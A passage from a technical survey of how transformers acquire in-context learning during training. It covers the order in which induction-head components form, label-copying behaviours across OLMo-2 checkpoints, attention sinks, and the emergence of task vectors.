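*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier proof for a softmax attention layer that solves several regression tasks at once, each with its own part of the input and label. It divides training into three phases. In a long warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialise in one task. The loss then drops suddenly as each head specialises fully and stops interfering with the others, and finally the weights converge. The proof requires the key and query weights to start out equal and already aligned with the structure of the data. In the illustrated run, the starting values determine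 which head takes which task, so specialisation can be predictable even when the assignment depends on arbitrary starting weights.

### A two-layer model that copies labels

One-layer models in the stacked format can't show when a model learns to pair inputs with labels, because the prompt already pairs them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which items and labels are separate tokens. The prompt lists items, each followed by its label, then repeats one item, and the model has to give that item's label. The first model studied is a standard transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers.

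In the trained model, each head's output-value map turns the vectors it retrieves into a new set of vectors, so later weights can distinguish a token's own identity from one copied from another token. If the first map were the identity matrix, a label token and the item's own token would both contain the item's vector, and the next layer could not easily distinguish them. When Muşat and colleagues use these new vectors as coordinates for the remaining weights, each weight matrix has a simple dominant pattern. The first key-query map links each position to the one before it. The second links the query to tokens that received a copy of the same item, and the final matrix turns the retrieved label into the answer.

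To analyse training, they simplify the model. It has no value or output matrices, and each layer places what it retrieves beside the existing vector, so copies and originals stay apart automatically. If all weights start at zero and the data favour no direction, 19 numbers describe every weight matrix throughout training. Only three become large:

- $\alpha$ sets how strongly a label token attends to the item before it.
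- $\beta$ sets how strongly the query attends to a token that has received a matching item.
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the answer depends on the retrieved label.

Training only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ gives almost the same loss curve, slightly faster. With $N$ pairs in the prompt, Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ exceeds one half first, after a time of order $N$. $\beta$ follows and then $\alpha$, both after a time of order $N^2$. Doubling the length of a long prompt should therefore make the mechanism take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes orthogonal vectors and queries that always repeat the last item.

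The parts appear in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them, and a prompt with ten pairs shows why. Before training, attention is uniform, so the correct label makes up about 1/20 of the average that reaches the answer. That is enough for $\gamma$ to start growing. The last label token also receives an average of everything up to its own position, and its item makes up 1/20 of that average. The second layer can learn to match on this faint copy, but a small increase in a token's score raises its attention by only about 1/20 of that increase. Together, these two factors make the signal for learning the match of order $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, a clearer copy of the item directly improves the answer, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

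Matching can thus begin before the first layer has learned to copy the right item, as long as untrained attention supplies a trace of it. Bietti and colleagues' three-step construction, described earlier, follows the same order. Von Oswald and colleagues observed that the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before the error fell, which is also consistent with the first layer being the last part of the mechanism to form.

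However, whether $\gamma$ starts early depends on the task. In the balanced two-label prompts discussed earlier, the output side gets no signal until attention somewhat favors matches. The theorem also can't show when output-value maps form, because the simplified model has none.

Evidence from language models also indicates that attention patterns develop relatively late. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that early learning happens in the values, feed-forward layers and embeddings. Average attention patterns barely change at first, then reorganise rapidly as induction heads form.

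*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the attention computation, so a model no longer needed an earlier layer for it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In Muşat and colleagues' terms, supplying the item in full removes one of the two factors of $1/N$.

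*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones, using a network with eight heads. The head that formed first reached 98% accuracy on its own, and later heads were better at copying the labels that earlier ones copied badly. But training the first head with just one other brought the loss curve much closer to the full network's, which counts against the idea that later heads form only to correct the remaining errors.

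### Checkpoints of language models

Gao and Gao looked for a similar sequence in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Each prompt had four examples, with either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each. They ran 30 prompts of each kind on six checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model and five of the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Behaviour | 1B model | 7B model |
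|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that repeats | from the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | from the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Copies nothing when no label repeats | from between 315 and 839 billion tokens | from the first checkpoint |
| Selects a label by class | never, up to 4 trillion tokens | by 630 billion tokens |

The inferred order is copying, then a default of copying nothing, then selection by class. No single model shows all three steps. The 1B model shows the second step after the first but never reaches the third. In the 7B model, the first two are already present at the start of the series.

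The third measure, the margin between the correct label and another on prompts where no label repeats, is also hard to interpret because a mature model tends to copy nothing on these prompts. A model could select by class when labels repeat and still fail this test. In the 7B model, accuracy at 630 billion tokens was 67% (20 of 30 prompts), and guessing between two labels would do at least as well about one time in 20. The margin was still positive at the end of training, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

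The behaviour called "copying nothing" may not have the same cause in every model. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels made the trained 1B model give a label more often on prompts without repeats, raising the share from 17% to 73%. In the trained 7B model and in Qwen, removing these heads lowered the share.

Reader heads with nothing to copy attend to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares when induction heads and attention sinks appear, using ten checkpoints from each of three other models. In OLMo 1B, the first checkpoint with three induction heads came at 23 billion training tokens, and the first where half of all heads attended mainly to the first token came at 264 billion. In OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, the figures were 20 and 419 billion. These results support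 the idea that copying develops before many heads default to copying nothing. In Pythia 1B, both kinds of head first appeared at the same checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. The share of sink heads in OLMo 1B rose from 7% to 70% between two successive measurements, which Xu calls a sharp transition. But the model trained on 147 billion tokens between those measurements, and the rise could have been steady over that period.

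### A transformer that needs no default

Gao and Gao explain their sequence by arguing that a model can't suppress copying before it copies, and can't match on a class before earlier heads have written that class into the label tokens. The first claim is plausible. But neither claim explains why a model should learn to copy nothing by default before it learns to select by class, and results from their own small transformer show that it doesn't have to.

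This model was trained from scratch and has four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. The vocabulary has 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A sentence is three words that share exactly one class, and every prompt has two to six examples with freshly drawn labels. The model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps.

With ordinary training prompts, the model learned both halves of the lookup, writing the class and reading the labels. Swapping a label token's contents in the layers that write the class changed the answer by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read the labels. But the model had no signal to turn off this reading when labels did not repeat. Copying always gave the right answer in training, so such a signal would not have improved its training performance.

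In a third training set, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed the signal.

| Training prompts | Margin, repeated labels | Margin, no repeats | Accuracy of a direction that separates the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without repeats, consistent labels | 8.8 | 8.8 | 60% |
| Repeated labels only | 10.4 | 10.3 | 54% |
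| Unpredictable answer without repeats | 8.7 to 9.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 | 81% to 100% |

The first two rows each show one of three runs. Steering along the direction partly confirmed that it matters. In two of the four runs, steering cut the margin on prompts with repeats from about 9 to about 1, compared with 6 to 7 for a random direction. On prompts without repeats, it raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0 in one of those two runs and from 2.0 to 4.0 in a third. The fourth run responded only weakly to steering either way.

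The training data therefore determined whether this part formed, and class selection did not depend on it. Gao and Gao don't report the order in which the small model's other parts appeared. The model would be a good one for studying that order, since it is small enough to checkpoint often.

### Representing a task and using it

The task vectors described in the previous section involve a similar dependence. A vector that identifies the task is useless unless later layers respond to it, and those layers can't respond to a distinction the vector doesn't contain. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) find that task encoding (forming the vector) and task decoding (responding to it) emerge together during training.

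A 12-layer transformer was trained on regression with 16 input entries, divided into four groups of four. In each prompt, the labels depended on only one group, and the model had to infer which. At first, the residual stream was similar for all four groups, and the model fitted all 16 entries at once. The representation of the first group then became distinct from the others, and the model began fitting only that group's four entries when the labels depended on it. Later, all four representations were distinct, and the model used a different method for each group.

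Activation patching at two points in training shows that the model used these differences. Han and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 5 with the average for another group. At the intermediate stage, swaps among the three groups that were still clustered together had little effect on the loss, but swaps between any of them and the first group raised it sharply. At the end of training, swaps between any two groups raised the loss sharply.

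Two training snapshots can't rule out a short delay between the halves, and results from a fully trained language model show that one can occur without the other. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with four examples per prompt. Decodability is how often an activation's nearest neighbours identify its task.

| Change to the model or prompt | Word classes: decodability / accuracy | Binary arithmetic: decodability / accuracy |
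|---|---|---|
| none | 0.68 / 25.5% | 0.43 / 26.2% |
| train the first ten layers further | 0.95 / 69.4% | 0.85 / 90.2% |
| train the last ten layers further | 0.68 / 33.9% | 0.43 / 66.3% |
| prompt that makes the task clearer | 0.97 / 34.4% | 0.90 / 57.2% |

Training the last ten layers raised accuracy on arithmetic by 40 percentage points, even though it can't change the earlier activations that this measure uses. Clearer prompts made the word-class tasks almost perfectly identifiable but left accuracy at 34%. Encoding and decoding can therefore each improve without an equal gain in the other. They probably appear together in the small model because they share a training signal that does little to develop either one alone.

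Not every mixture of tasks produces separate representations. Han and colleagues trained a model on several families of regression tasks that can be solved in much the same way, and it learned most of them while their representations continued to overlap. In checkpoints of OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy rose together gradually.

### Which orders are forced

Changing a model's training objective gives stronger evidence about whether one ability depends on another than watching the model learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) leaves out the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which removes much of the pressure to copy. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and lacked the usual sudden transition, but they could still learn tasks whose answers are absent from the prompt. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require strong copying.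 The experiment doesn't show whether it requires any copying, because some remained.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and lose that behaviour as they take on their later role. It finds no heads that change in the other direction. Together with the previous result, this suggests that task vectors often develop from copying in ordinary training but can also develop without it.

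The order may also depend on the optimiser. In Muşat and colleagues' theorem, it comes from differences in gradient size. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so it could narrow the gap between a signal of order $1/N$ and one of order $1/N^2$, unless noise swamps the weaker signal. $\alpha$ would still depend on the other two parts, because with zero initialisation the first layer receives no useful gradient until a later part of the network uses its output.

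Tracking a component across training checkpoints is also difficult. Xu compares the induction heads present when the behaviour first appears with the final set, and finds that only about a third of all the heads in the two sets belong to both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the correct token more than 150 times as much attention as a typical head did, but almost all of that difference had disappeared by the end of training. Tracing only the final heads backwards would miss these early heads and date the mechanism too late.

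Not even this kind of record exists for the heads that write an example's class into its label token. The OLMo-2 tests measure only behaviour, so a failure to select by class could mean that the class was never written, that no head read it, or that the label information did not reach the answer. At each checkpoint, replacing the label tokens' activations with those from a prompt in which one sentence has been changed would help separate these cases. To test whether writing has to come before reading, one could hold the middle layers' attention weights fixed for part of training and see whether class-matching heads still begin to form.
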